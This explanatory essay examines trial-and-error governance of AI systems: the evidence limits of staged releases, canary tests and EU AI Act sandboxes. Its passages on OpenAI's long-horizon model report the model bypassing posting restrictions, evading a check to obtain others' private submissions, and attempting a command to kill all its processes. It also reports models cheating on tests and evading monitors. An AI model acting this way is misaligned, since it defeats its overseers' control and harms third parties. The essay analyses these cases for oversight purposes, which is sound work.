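# Governing deployed AI systems by trial and error, and the limits of the evidence it yields

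## What governing by trial and error means, and what counts as evidence

Governing a technology by trial and error means putting it to use under provisional rules, watching the results, and changing the rules when the results are bad. AI developers do this when they release a chatbot to some users first, read the complaints, and adjust what it will answer. Regulators do it when they let a few firms test a product under supervision before writing a rule for everyone. In AI, the practice is called iterative deployment. The developer releases systems step by step and uses what it observes to revise its safeguards and its later systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted this practice for its releases. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from a system, such as training, a filter on its answers, monitoring, or a limit on who gets access.

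Governing a deployed AI system by trial and error is a cycle in which the developer releases the system, observes what goes wrong, infers why, revises a safeguard, and then widens access or withdraws the system. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, describes nearly the same cycle for public policy, in which policymakers establish a policy, observe its effects, correct for the undesired ones, then observe and correct again. This description leaves out the step of inferring what caused the effects, which is much of what makes the method difficult.

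Suppose a company's chatbot has 20,000 users. In March, the company receives 100 complaints about dangerous advice on medicine doses. On 1 April, it adds a filter that catches questions about doses and refers the user to a pharmacist. In April, it receives 60 complaints. The company concludes that the filter works and switches it on in all its other products. It has completed a full cycle of trial and error, but its conclusion may still be wrong.

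### Why anyone governs this way

The alternative to trial and error is to work out the harms in advance and write rules against them. This often fails, and the standard explanation is what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the harms are hard to know early because young technologies keep changing and their effects show only once people have built them into products and spread them widely. This same adoption makes the technology harder to control.

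Control can be lost for political as well as technical reasons. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) argues that new industries gain enough political capital to defeat rules before agencies can justify making any. It proposes a moratorium during which regulators organise experiments on the risks, and applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. Regulators would still learn by trial, but they would run the trials before the technology enters general use.

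Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that can be reversed and corrected, rather than to try to predict better. He examined what makes mature technologies hard to change, including long lead times, large scale and competition. This half of his argument deserves more attention. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite him far more than they engage with his work. Combined with his remedy, the dilemma is a reason to release a system only in a form that the developer can still withdraw, though on its own it might seem to justify releasing early to see what happens.

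The philosopher Karl Popper had already made a related case for small reforms in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). As the encyclopedia entry *piecemeal social engineering* summarises it, he argued that the growth of knowledge shapes history and that nobody can predict future knowledge, so the only rationally justifiable reforms are small ones, amended continuously. In a passage that Econlib quotes, his reformer compares the results he expected with those he got, and avoids reforms so complex that he cannot "disentangle causes and effects". Small steps limit the damage and make it easier to tell what caused a result. A company that changes its filter, its model and its complaint form in the same week will learn very little from the next month's complaints. The passage doesn't mention that small changes also tend to have small effects, which are hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation.

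Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, objected to the very aim of preventing error. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that "without error there is no learning" (Wildavsky, 1979). He reasoned that a rule allowing no trial without a guarantee against error would stop nearly everything new, because proving that no harm will occur means ruling out one hypothetical harm after another. With fewer trials, there would be fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors would stay uncorrected. He also argued that doing nothing carries risks.

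He called the two strategies anticipation (preventing harm before it occurs) and resilience (recovering from harm and learning from it). Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only for someone who knows what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience needs much less foresight but large general reserves, such as knowledge, wealth and organisational capacity, that people can use on problems they did not expect.

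In his letter, Wildavsky asked for a balance between resilience and advance protection against the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, a society has to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His argument is strong against anyone who demands a guarantee, but much weaker against someone who asks for a month of testing first, since testing also produces errors to learn from, and those errors are less harmful.

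### The conditions for the method

Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that American regulators had done badly. They looked at toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research (splicing genetic material from one organism into another), the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and found more learning from error than they had expected. They also stated most clearly the conditions for learning this way. Trial and error works well when the effects of errors are "bearably mild" and when intelligible news of them arrives fairly soon after the policy starts. Collingridge adds a third condition, that decisions be reversible so that errors can be corrected.

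When a chatbot reveals one user's medical history to another, the harm is limited and the company may notice it within the hour, but can never undo it. Pesticides posed a different problem, because evidence of some harms came slowly. Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began spraying inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, and by the 1890s agricultural experts were advising growers not to spray until the blossom was over. But persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate.

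Where a condition fails, Morone and Woodhouse would rather restore it than give up on trial and error:

- If errors could be severe, protect against the worst consequences first and experiment afterwards.
- If news of errors comes too slowly, try several alternatives at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium.
- If causes are tangled, run pilot programmes that hold the other influences steady. They concede that pilots have met political obstacles and sometimes given ambiguous results.

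Morone and Woodhouse's strongest example is recombinant DNA. In the mid-1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios. As the tests and ordinary laboratory experience proved reassuring, the agency gradually relaxed its rules, until it had dropped every prohibition and most of the containment requirements. Morone and Woodhouse admit that this was the easiest of their five problems, because laboratories could contain the hazard and test it. Regulators of nuclear power never relied on ordinary trial and error because the possible errors were plainly unacceptable, and errors of that kind call for other methods.

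### What the fall in complaints could mean

All these authors assume that somebody can interpret the result of a trial correctly. The invented company counted 100 complaints in March and 60 in April, and it attributed the drop of 40 to the filter.

The number it needs is a different one: how many complaints the same 20,000 users would have sent in April without the filter. This is the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same users over the same period without the change. Suppose it is 80, because the flu season ended in March and fewer people were asking about medicines. Then:

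- change from March to April: 60 − 100 = −40
- effect of the filter: 60 − 80 = −20
- effect of the season: 80 − 100 = −20

The filter had half the effect the company believes it had. The season confounded the result. Confounding occurs when something else that affects the outcome changes along with the thing under study. Morone and Woodhouse give the example of a police department that changes its patrols and then sees crime fall, when the cause could be the economy, another social programme or the weather. If crime instead rises for outside reasons, the department may abandon a tactic that was working.

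Nobody can observe the 80 complaints expected without the filter, because the same users cannot both have the filter and not have it in April. Randomisation lets the company estimate that number from other users. The company randomly assigns 10,000 users to the filter and keeps the other 10,000 on the old version. Both groups are observed in the same April, and chance alone decides who is in which, so the season affects them alike. If the filtered group sends 30 complaints and the other sends 40, the estimated effect is 10 fewer complaints per 10,000 users, or 20 fewer across all 20,000, which matches the true figure.

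Even so, the company should not be very confident. If complaints arrive independently, two groups with identical filters and 70 complaints between them would differ by 10 or more somewhat more than one time in four. With ten times as many users, and 300 complaints against 400, chance would almost never produce the gap. A larger trial is needed because randomisation removes only the systematic differences between groups, not the accidental ones. This makes Popper's small steps harder to evaluate, since the effect of a milder filter would take a still larger trial to detect.

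Now suppose that the company randomises only among 2,000 volunteers from its early-access programme, most of them programmers. Programmers trying out a new chatbot hardly ever ask it about doses, so the filter has almost nothing to catch. Each half sends one complaint, and the filter looks useless. This is an example of selection, which occurs when the participants in a trial differ systematically from the people to whom its result will be applied, as volunteers usually do. Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental Regulations for AI*, says that experimental legal rules should in theory apply to a representative sample and start from clear objectives, so that regulators can evaluate what happened.

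Randomisation does not solve the problem of feedback either. Feedback occurs when a system or safeguard changes the behaviour or data that people later use to judge or retrain it. (Morone and Woodhouse use the word to mean the process by which errors become apparent.) Suppose that in May 1,000 users, tired of referrals to the pharmacist, take their questions to another company's chatbot, and complaints drop to 45. The company's figures improve whether or not anyone is safer. Other users learn to rephrase their questions so that the filter misses them. If the company then retrains the filter on its May conversations, labelling as dangerous only what the old filter caught, the new filter will miss the same rephrased questions. A randomised test could correctly show that the filter reduces complaints to this company without showing whether fewer people take the wrong dose.

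### Three claims that a trial may support

The modest claim is only that something happened, in this case that complaints fell from 100 to 60. Checking this is mostly a matter of counting, but the count can mislead. If the company moved its complaint button two menus deeper in April, users may have reported fewer problems without having fewer. A true observation can also be given a false explanation. In 1925 newspapers blamed an outbreak of illness in southern New Jersey and Philadelphia on pesticide residues on fruit. People had fallen ill, but according to Morone and Woodhouse the residues were not the cause. The false alarm was still useful, more by luck than by method, because federal inspectors who followed up the story found apples with very high residues.

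The stronger claim that the safeguard caused the change needs a counterfactual. Randomisation provides the cleanest one, but there are other sources. Reeve Bull, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error*, suggests that agencies use the thresholds already in their rules. If a rule exempts firms with revenue below $100 million, the agency can compare firms at $99 million with firms at $101 million, which should be nearly identical otherwise. (The comparison weakens if firms hold their revenue down to stay exempt.) A crude physical test can sometimes provide useful evidence too. Early entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. They would have needed a second netted tree, left unsprayed, to rule out the netting as the cause.

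The most ambitious claim is that the effect will recur with other users, in another country or on next year's model. Even a flawless randomised test in April does not establish this. Morone and Woodhouse warn of decision makers who learn a tactic in one place, apply it in another and are surprised when it fails. Bull adds that an agency may have to repeat an experiment because conditions have changed. Knowing why the effect arose helps predict whether it will recur. If the chatbot filter tested in April works by recognising English drug names, the company has good reason to expect little from it in its Portuguese product.

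The claim a developer or regulator needs to establish depends on the decision. Stopping something dangerous may require little more than evidence that harm occurred and a plausible link. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos in 1974 despite signs that it caused nervous disorders, and quickly rescinded the approval after the press reported severe nervous disorders among workers at a Texas plant that made it. Waiting for a controlled comparison would have been unreasonable. Keeping a filter that also turns away nurses with legitimate questions requires evidence of a causal benefit, because the filter is certain to block some legitimate use. Widening access requires the strongest claim, because it means applying a result to people who were not in the trial.

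## How developers release AI systems in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access to a system in steps, and each step depends on the results of the last. For a language model, the usual order is the developer's own staff, then a group of vetted outsiders, then a small share of ordinary traffic, then everyone. A failure at an early step affects few people, and the developer can still withdraw the system.

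### Who meets the system, and what can go wrong in front of them

Developers first release a model to their own employees, who use it for their work, often programming. At this stage the developer can record nearly everything, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this stage for Astra, which the company released in September 2026. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and its use was then restricted for a period before staff at large could use it as a coding agent. Monitors watched every session in which the model used tools, and paged people who could stop the work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security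 controls.

Employees give the model long and difficult tasks, so internal use is good at exposing actions that nobody asked for. It exposes little misuse, because hardly any employees try to commit fraud, and it reveals little about how a frightened teenager will use the model. Internal use can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later.

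Vetted testers are outsiders whom the developer has chosen and can identify, such as researchers, security firms and large customers. The developer has their written reports as well as its own logs. Testers bring tasks that staff would not have thought of, and they can tell when an answer in their own field is subtly wrong. The group does not include anonymous attackers or careless beginners. Testers may also hold back, because sharing unflattering outputs could lose them their early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, raises this concern and suggests that a neutral board, rather than the developer, should decide who gets in.

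The developer then sends a small share of traffic to the new version, so ordinary users try it, perhaps without knowing that it is new. The developer logs requests, refusals, complaints, speed and cost. Common failures show up within hours, but rare ones usually don't. If the new version handles 10,000 requests and fails badly once in 100,000 on average, the developer has about a 10% chance of seeing even one such failure. Harms that take months to develop, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, will not appear in a week-long trial.

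General access opens the system to everyone, including people who mean harm, and brings enough requests for rare failures to occur. The developer's logs still cover only what happens within the product, so they can include a user's question about a medicine dose but not the dose the user took. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which anyone can run it), it has no logs of that use and cannot withdraw the model. Weights can also leak against the developer's will. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

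### Shadow running, canary release and rollback

A developer can use shadow running to test a safeguard before it affects anyone. The developer records what the safeguard would do with each live request, but the system responds as if the safeguard were absent. The company with the filter on dose questions could have run it this way throughout March. If the filter had flagged 500 requests, staff could have read them and counted how many came from nurses and students.

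Shadow running cannot show what people do after a refusal, because nobody receives one. This limitation is more serious for an agent, a model that carries out a task through many actions. When the agent takes an action that the safeguard would have blocked, the session continues, so the safeguard's later decisions concern situations that would not have arisen if it had been active.

OpenAI used the same idea in a simulation. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat. The safeguards ran in observation-only mode so that the results reflected the models' own behaviour. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These results are evidence about the two models, but they don't measure how well the safeguards would have stopped Sol.

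A canary release lets the new version act, but only on a small share of traffic. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) lists other limits a developer can set: the customers exposed, the tools switched on, the number of actions, the data within reach, the running time and the budget. He wants the stop condition fixed in advance and someone given explicit authority to stop the release. The new version must not modify itself during the canary, because the developer would then be watching a different system from the one it tested. For an agent that can alter records, he thinks shadow running or human approval may suit better than live action. Lonkar has not tried his scheme on a real agent, though most of it is ordinary caution.

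When a canary goes badly, the developer rolls back to the earlier version. If the new version wrote to an agent's long-term memory, the old version inherits what it wrote unless the developer also restores an earlier copy of the memory. Rolling back does not undo the emails the agent sent or the payments it made. Lonkar advises identifying irreversible actions before switching the new version on and putting stricter controls on them.

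### GPT-2 and the search for misuse

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continues any text it receives. The company published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion-parameter model in November. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

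Four research groups worked with OpenAI to study GPT-2. Cornell University studied how readily people believe AI-generated text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could detect its output. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the full model.

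Some of this evidence was useful. In Cornell's survey, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter model at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. The last increase was small, and OpenAI counted that as a reason to release the full model.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which was much weaker support. It had published the weights, so it had no record of what people were generating and had to look for misuse from outside. It also could not reliably recognise GPT-2's text. In August it had estimated that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, and its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose that one post in a thousand is synthetic and that the detector is right 95% of the time on human text too. In a million posts, it correctly flags 950 and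 wrongly flags 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. OpenAI could therefore have found no strong evidence of misuse even if a competent disinformation campaign had been under way.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also thought misuse would become more likely as the generated text became more coherent, so seeing little misuse of a smaller model over one summer is weak evidence about a larger one. OpenAI had only partial control over who had the technology. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he would publish his own copy.

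### The long-horizon model

OpenAI had far better logs in 2026, when it gave some of its staff a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during this limited and monitored use, the model did things that the existing evaluations had not captured. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

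One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post on a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions, bypassing restrictions meant to stop it from posting publicly. On another task, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and found a way around the check that blocked its first attempt. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so controls that judged one action at a time were poorly suited to catching the sequence.

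OpenAI quickly closed the public contest entry, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by a model from Anthropic, a rival company. Sharing a better training method harmed no one, but if the entry had contained a customer's records, closing it would have been too late to keep them private.

OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes:

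- It turned the incidents into new adversarial tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, which its models had been getting wrong.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, and can pause the session and ask the user whether to go on.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of the internal environments where it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

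The replay is good evidence that the new safeguards can catch the kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. But OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so the replay is weaker evidence that they can catch new kinds. The next unwanted action may differ from those the monitor was designed to catch, just as these failures differed from what the earlier evaluations tested for.

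The set was also small, and OpenAI gives no counts. If, for example, the model misbehaved in 12 of the reruns and the monitor caught 10, the catch rate would be 83%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. OpenAI notes that a rerun need not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment, so some reruns may have contained nothing to catch. Since OpenAI chose the environments for their past failures, the replay couldn't show how often the monitor would interrupt innocent work. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has kept tuning it to interrupt less, so the replay results will eventually stop describing the version in use.

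The examples make the "low severity" rating less reassuring. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran and did no damage. OpenAI seems to have based the rating more on the outcome than on what the model attempted.

The quiet weeks also provide some evidence, but less than the replay. A few weeks of limited use could reveal few rare failures, and the staff may have chosen safer tasks or watched more closely after the earlier incidents. A circumvention that the monitor missed would be recorded only if a person happened to notice it. OpenAI had also changed the model, the monitor and the interface together, so nobody could tell which change caused any improvement.

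This evidence was probably enough for OpenAI to restore limited access for its own staff, since it was monitoring their use and could pause access again. The same evidence would be a poor basis for releasing the model to the public.

### Who received which parts of Astra

OpenAI released Astra in stages, expanding both who could use it and which capabilities they could use. It had concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

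OpenAI already had a programme called Daybreak for security professionals. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak's Blue tier offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber guardrails. The Red tier offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained specially for vulnerability research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The September plan for Astra added a smaller group that would get access before these customers.

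| Group | What it received | When |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha testers", including the US government and firms in OpenAI's trusted-access programme | Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities | First |
| Daybreak Blue customers | Advanced capabilities for defensive work | After the alpha testers |
| Paying ChatGPT users and software developers | Astra with defensive tasks such as secure code review; safeguards block the creation of exploits | In the days after 3 September |

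OpenAI also released the general model to a limited set of Daybreak organisations before paying users, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the limits on what ordinary users could do with it. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also stop some users' legitimate tasks unrelated to security, particularly long-running ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

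OpenAI justified the general release largely with tests. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI planned to base wider access to the advanced capabilities on what it observed among the alpha testers. Forlini reports that OpenAI would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse.

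This condition for the next stage has no measure or threshold, and it is hard to think of a result that would clearly fail it. Forlini also reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical revenue stream. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon. On 5 November, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI introduced a specialised model for finding and validating exploitable flaws and invited security teams to join Daybreak.

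Relying on observation is also difficult because a model may be able to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's tests, Astra controlled its own chain of thought better than Sol did, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers instructed it to. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Why early groups give misleading results

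Because of selection, the results of one stage can mislead developers about the next, even with perfect logs and a randomised comparison. The best measurement of this comes from trials of energy-saving letters. Opower, an American company, works with utilities to send households a letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and offers tips for saving. Nearly every programme was a randomised trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 of these trials, with 8.6 million households at 58 utilities, and tests how well the first ten sites predicted the other 101.

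In the first ten sites, with about 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by 1.67% in the first year. In the later sites they cut it by 1.26%. Both figures adjust for how often the letters went out. Using the early result to predict the later effect would have overstated it by about a third.

Allcott had detailed data on the early households, so he tried to correct for their differences from the later ones. One method gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones, and predicted savings of 1.66%. The other assumed that the effect varied linearly with each household characteristic, and predicted 1.92%, which was less accurate than making no correction. The second method raised the prediction because later sites had more homes with electric heating, and such homes had saved more in the early trials. In a national programme, the two predictions would have overstated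 first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

The early sites differed from later ones in several ways that affected the results. Utilities often began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. Richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their residents responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had good results, then got smaller effects. Only the choice of heavy users was deliberate targeting. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in effects over time.

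Allcott cites a similar case from medicine, with higher stakes. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low previous death rates. After the trials found the operation relatively effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

The vetted testers of an AI system resemble those hospitals in some respects, but the direction of the bias depends on what the developer measures. Estimates of benefits are probably biased in the same direction as in Allcott's data. A security team that already knows how to check and fix a flaw will get more out of Astra than a small firm with no such team, so the alpha testers' results will overstate how useful the model will be later.

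The testers will make the model look less prone to misuse, because they have given their names, have contracts to lose, and work to prevent attacks. One would expect no attacks from them even if the safeguards were worthless. The model may also take fewer unauthorised actions if security professionals isolate it more carefully than the average customer does.

Safeguards could wrongly refuse security testers more often than ordinary users, because testers constantly ask questions that sound like an attacker's. A developer that loosened a filter for everyone because its testers complained would be fitting it to unusual users. It is harder to predict whether testers will report more errors than ordinary users, because experts notice more but may say less if they fear losing access.

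How much this matters depends on how much each group differs from the next. The alpha testers and the Daybreak Blue group are both vetted defenders, so the first group's experience should carry over fairly well to the second, but it provides very little evidence about anonymous users.

Allcott suggests choosing trial sites at random from the places where a programme may eventually run. A developer could likewise fill some of the slots in each stage at random from the people due to get access next. When there are only a few slots, though, the developer may do better to choose testers for how much they differ from one another, including some who have never worked in security. In simulations of a programme for migrants, *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) found that randomly chosen sites sometimes led policymakers to decisions little better than those based on heavily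 biased sites.

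## How regulators run trials of AI systems and of rules

Unlike a developer, which can change only its product, a regulator can also change the rules, so it has to decide which of the two a trial is testing. Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants. The regulator can test whether the software complies with discrimination law by watching it rank real applicants under the existing law. To test whether the law should require a person to recheck every rejection, the regulator has to impose that requirement on some employers and not on others, then compare how applicants fare. A trial of the software could reveal bias in the rankings without showing whether rechecking would help.

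Regulators have several ways of running such trials:

- In a regulatory sandbox, firms test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed.
- In supervised real-world testing, a firm tries a product on real people before it has to meet all the requirements for sale.
- Temporary rules apply to some people or places until an expiry date, when the government decides whether to keep them.
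- With advance approval of planned updates, a regulator approves a product together with specified future changes and the tests that each change must pass.

### Sandboxes and temporary rules

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first regulatory sandbox in the mid-2010s, for financial technology firms. The model quickly spread to more than 70 jurisdictions, according to Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*. The name now covers different kinds of programme. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes (2025), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, distinguish three things a sandbox may offer: relaxed rules, a realistic place to test, and advice from the regulator. Some offer only advice. France's data protection authority calls its programme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because the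 authority cannot lift legal constraints.

In an early case from the Philippines, a trial of a product led to a rule. In 2004 the country had no rules for mobile money, and its central bank let two telecommunications firms pilot the service under close oversight. Five years later the bank issued guidelines on electronic money. It benefited from seeing how the services worked before it wrote the guidelines. But it had tried only one way of supervising them, so the pilot could not show whether stricter or looser supervision would have served customers better.

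Temporary rules can provide that comparison. Ranchordas describes two designs. In the first, the legislature lets part of the country, preferably chosen at random, depart from a national rule for a fixed period while the rest still follows it. In the second, the national government lets each local government write its own rule. This produces more ideas, but the places differ in other ways besides their rules, and any one rule may be tried in only one town.

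A temporary rule has to last long enough for its effects to appear. Ranchordas notes that complaints about an AI system that openly discriminates may arrive at once, while subtler, indirect discrimination may take much longer to show. A one-year rule could therefore expire with no recorded harm just before the discrimination became visible.

Lawyers long objected that experimental rules violate equal treatment because they impose different obligations on similar firms. An adviser to the EU's highest court answered in 2008 that the difference is acceptable if it is temporary and the trial follows objective criteria. Ranchordas wants experiments to have clear objectives and a representative sample so that they can be evaluated, and these features also make an experiment easier to defend in court.

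Governments often run trials of rules badly. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed France's experimental laws. It found that some had no clear objectives, others had contradictory ones, and officials had chosen samples badly. Officials had also cut trials short and applied the rules more widely before anyone had evaluated them. Extending a rule early does lasting damage to the evidence, because it leaves no one under the old rule for comparison.

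### From application to exit report under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed. Most providers of high-risk systems need no licence and assess their own compliance before selling a system. The Act gives them two ways to test it first, and the company with the ranking software could use either or both.

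Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. Under Article 58, the authority must use transparent and fair selection criteria and answer applications within three months. Small companies pay nothing to enter, apart from exceptional costs.

The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that sets out objectives, conditions, a timeframe, a methodology and requirements. They could agree to have people rank half the applicants and compare the results, but neither Article 57 nor 58 requires a comparison group.

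**Supervision.** The authority advises the company on finding and reducing risks, and involves the data protection authority if the test uses personal data. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as public health or transport. The hiring company would probably not qualify. If the software puts women at a disadvantage and the company cannot correct it, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation.

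A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for damage to third parties. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes doubt that this protection matters much for laboratory tests, because the sandbox comes before a product reaches the market, which is when most of the Act's duties begin.

If the company wants to rank real applicants, it also has to follow the rules for real-world testing. Article 61 requires it to get each applicant's freely given, informed consent before the test. Under the same article, applicants can refuse or withdraw at any time without penalty or explanation, and the company must tell them how to have the system's decision reversed or disregarded.

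Consent protects applicants, but it also means that the trial covers only those who agree, who may differ from those who refuse. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 5% of applicants with unbroken careers and 20% of those with gaps in their employment. If 700 of 1,000 applicants have unbroken careers and 300 have gaps, the software would wrongly reject 35 + 60 = 95 of them, or 9.5%. But people with gaps may distrust the software and refuse more often. If 600 of the first group and 100 of the second consent, the trial records 30 + 20 = 50 wrongful rejections among 700 people, or 7.1%. The company should report the two groups separately, but this helps only if it knows which differences between applicants matter.

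When a trial ends, the authority writes a report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can use it to help demonstrate compliance, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account". The public may read it only if the company and the authority both agree. A company whose product did badly has a reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably show better results than the trials as a whole. Each authority must also send the EU an annual report on incidents and lessons, and publish the report or an abstract of it.

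The company could skip the sandbox and test on real applicants under Article 60. It would submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority (the body that polices products on sale) and register the test in an EU database. The test could last up to six months, and the company could extend it by another six. The authority may inspect without warning, and the company must report serious incidents. But the authority has no duty to advise the company, and nobody has to write an exit report. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes conclude that regulators learn little from this route. They also expect it to be faster, which gives companies a reason to choose it over the sandbox.

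### A timetable that delays the learning

The EU changed these arrangements in July 2026 with a simplifying law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year. When negotiators agreed on this in May, only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

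| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force, as Cooley, a law firm, reports |
| 2 August 2026 | Wider provisions on real-world testing and sandbox access apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a working sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
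| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery and toys |

The last two dates, given in CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, leave little time for learning. Suppose a country opens its sandbox on the final permitted day and the hiring company applies at once. The authority may take until 2 November to answer, one month before the duties for hiring software begin. A World Bank study of 73 fintech sandboxes found that more than two-thirds ran tests lasting at least a year. The authority's first annual report would be due in August 2028, a year after the sandbox opened, and the rules it might help revise would already apply by then. The sandbox could still help with later products and later amendments.

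The Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox. Under the new Article 60a, member states may permit real-world tests of some further products, including vehicles and aircraft. The Omnibus clarifies that a company testing on real people inside a sandbox needs one combined plan; the earlier text left it unclear whether the company needed two.

As of April 2026, the European Commission had not adopted the implementing acts meant to set common rules for the sandboxes, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The paper also warns that authorities may have unequal resources and that companies may choose the less stringent authorities. If careful companies apply to demanding authorities and careless companies to lenient ones, differences in national results would reflect the quality of the applicants as well as the supervision.

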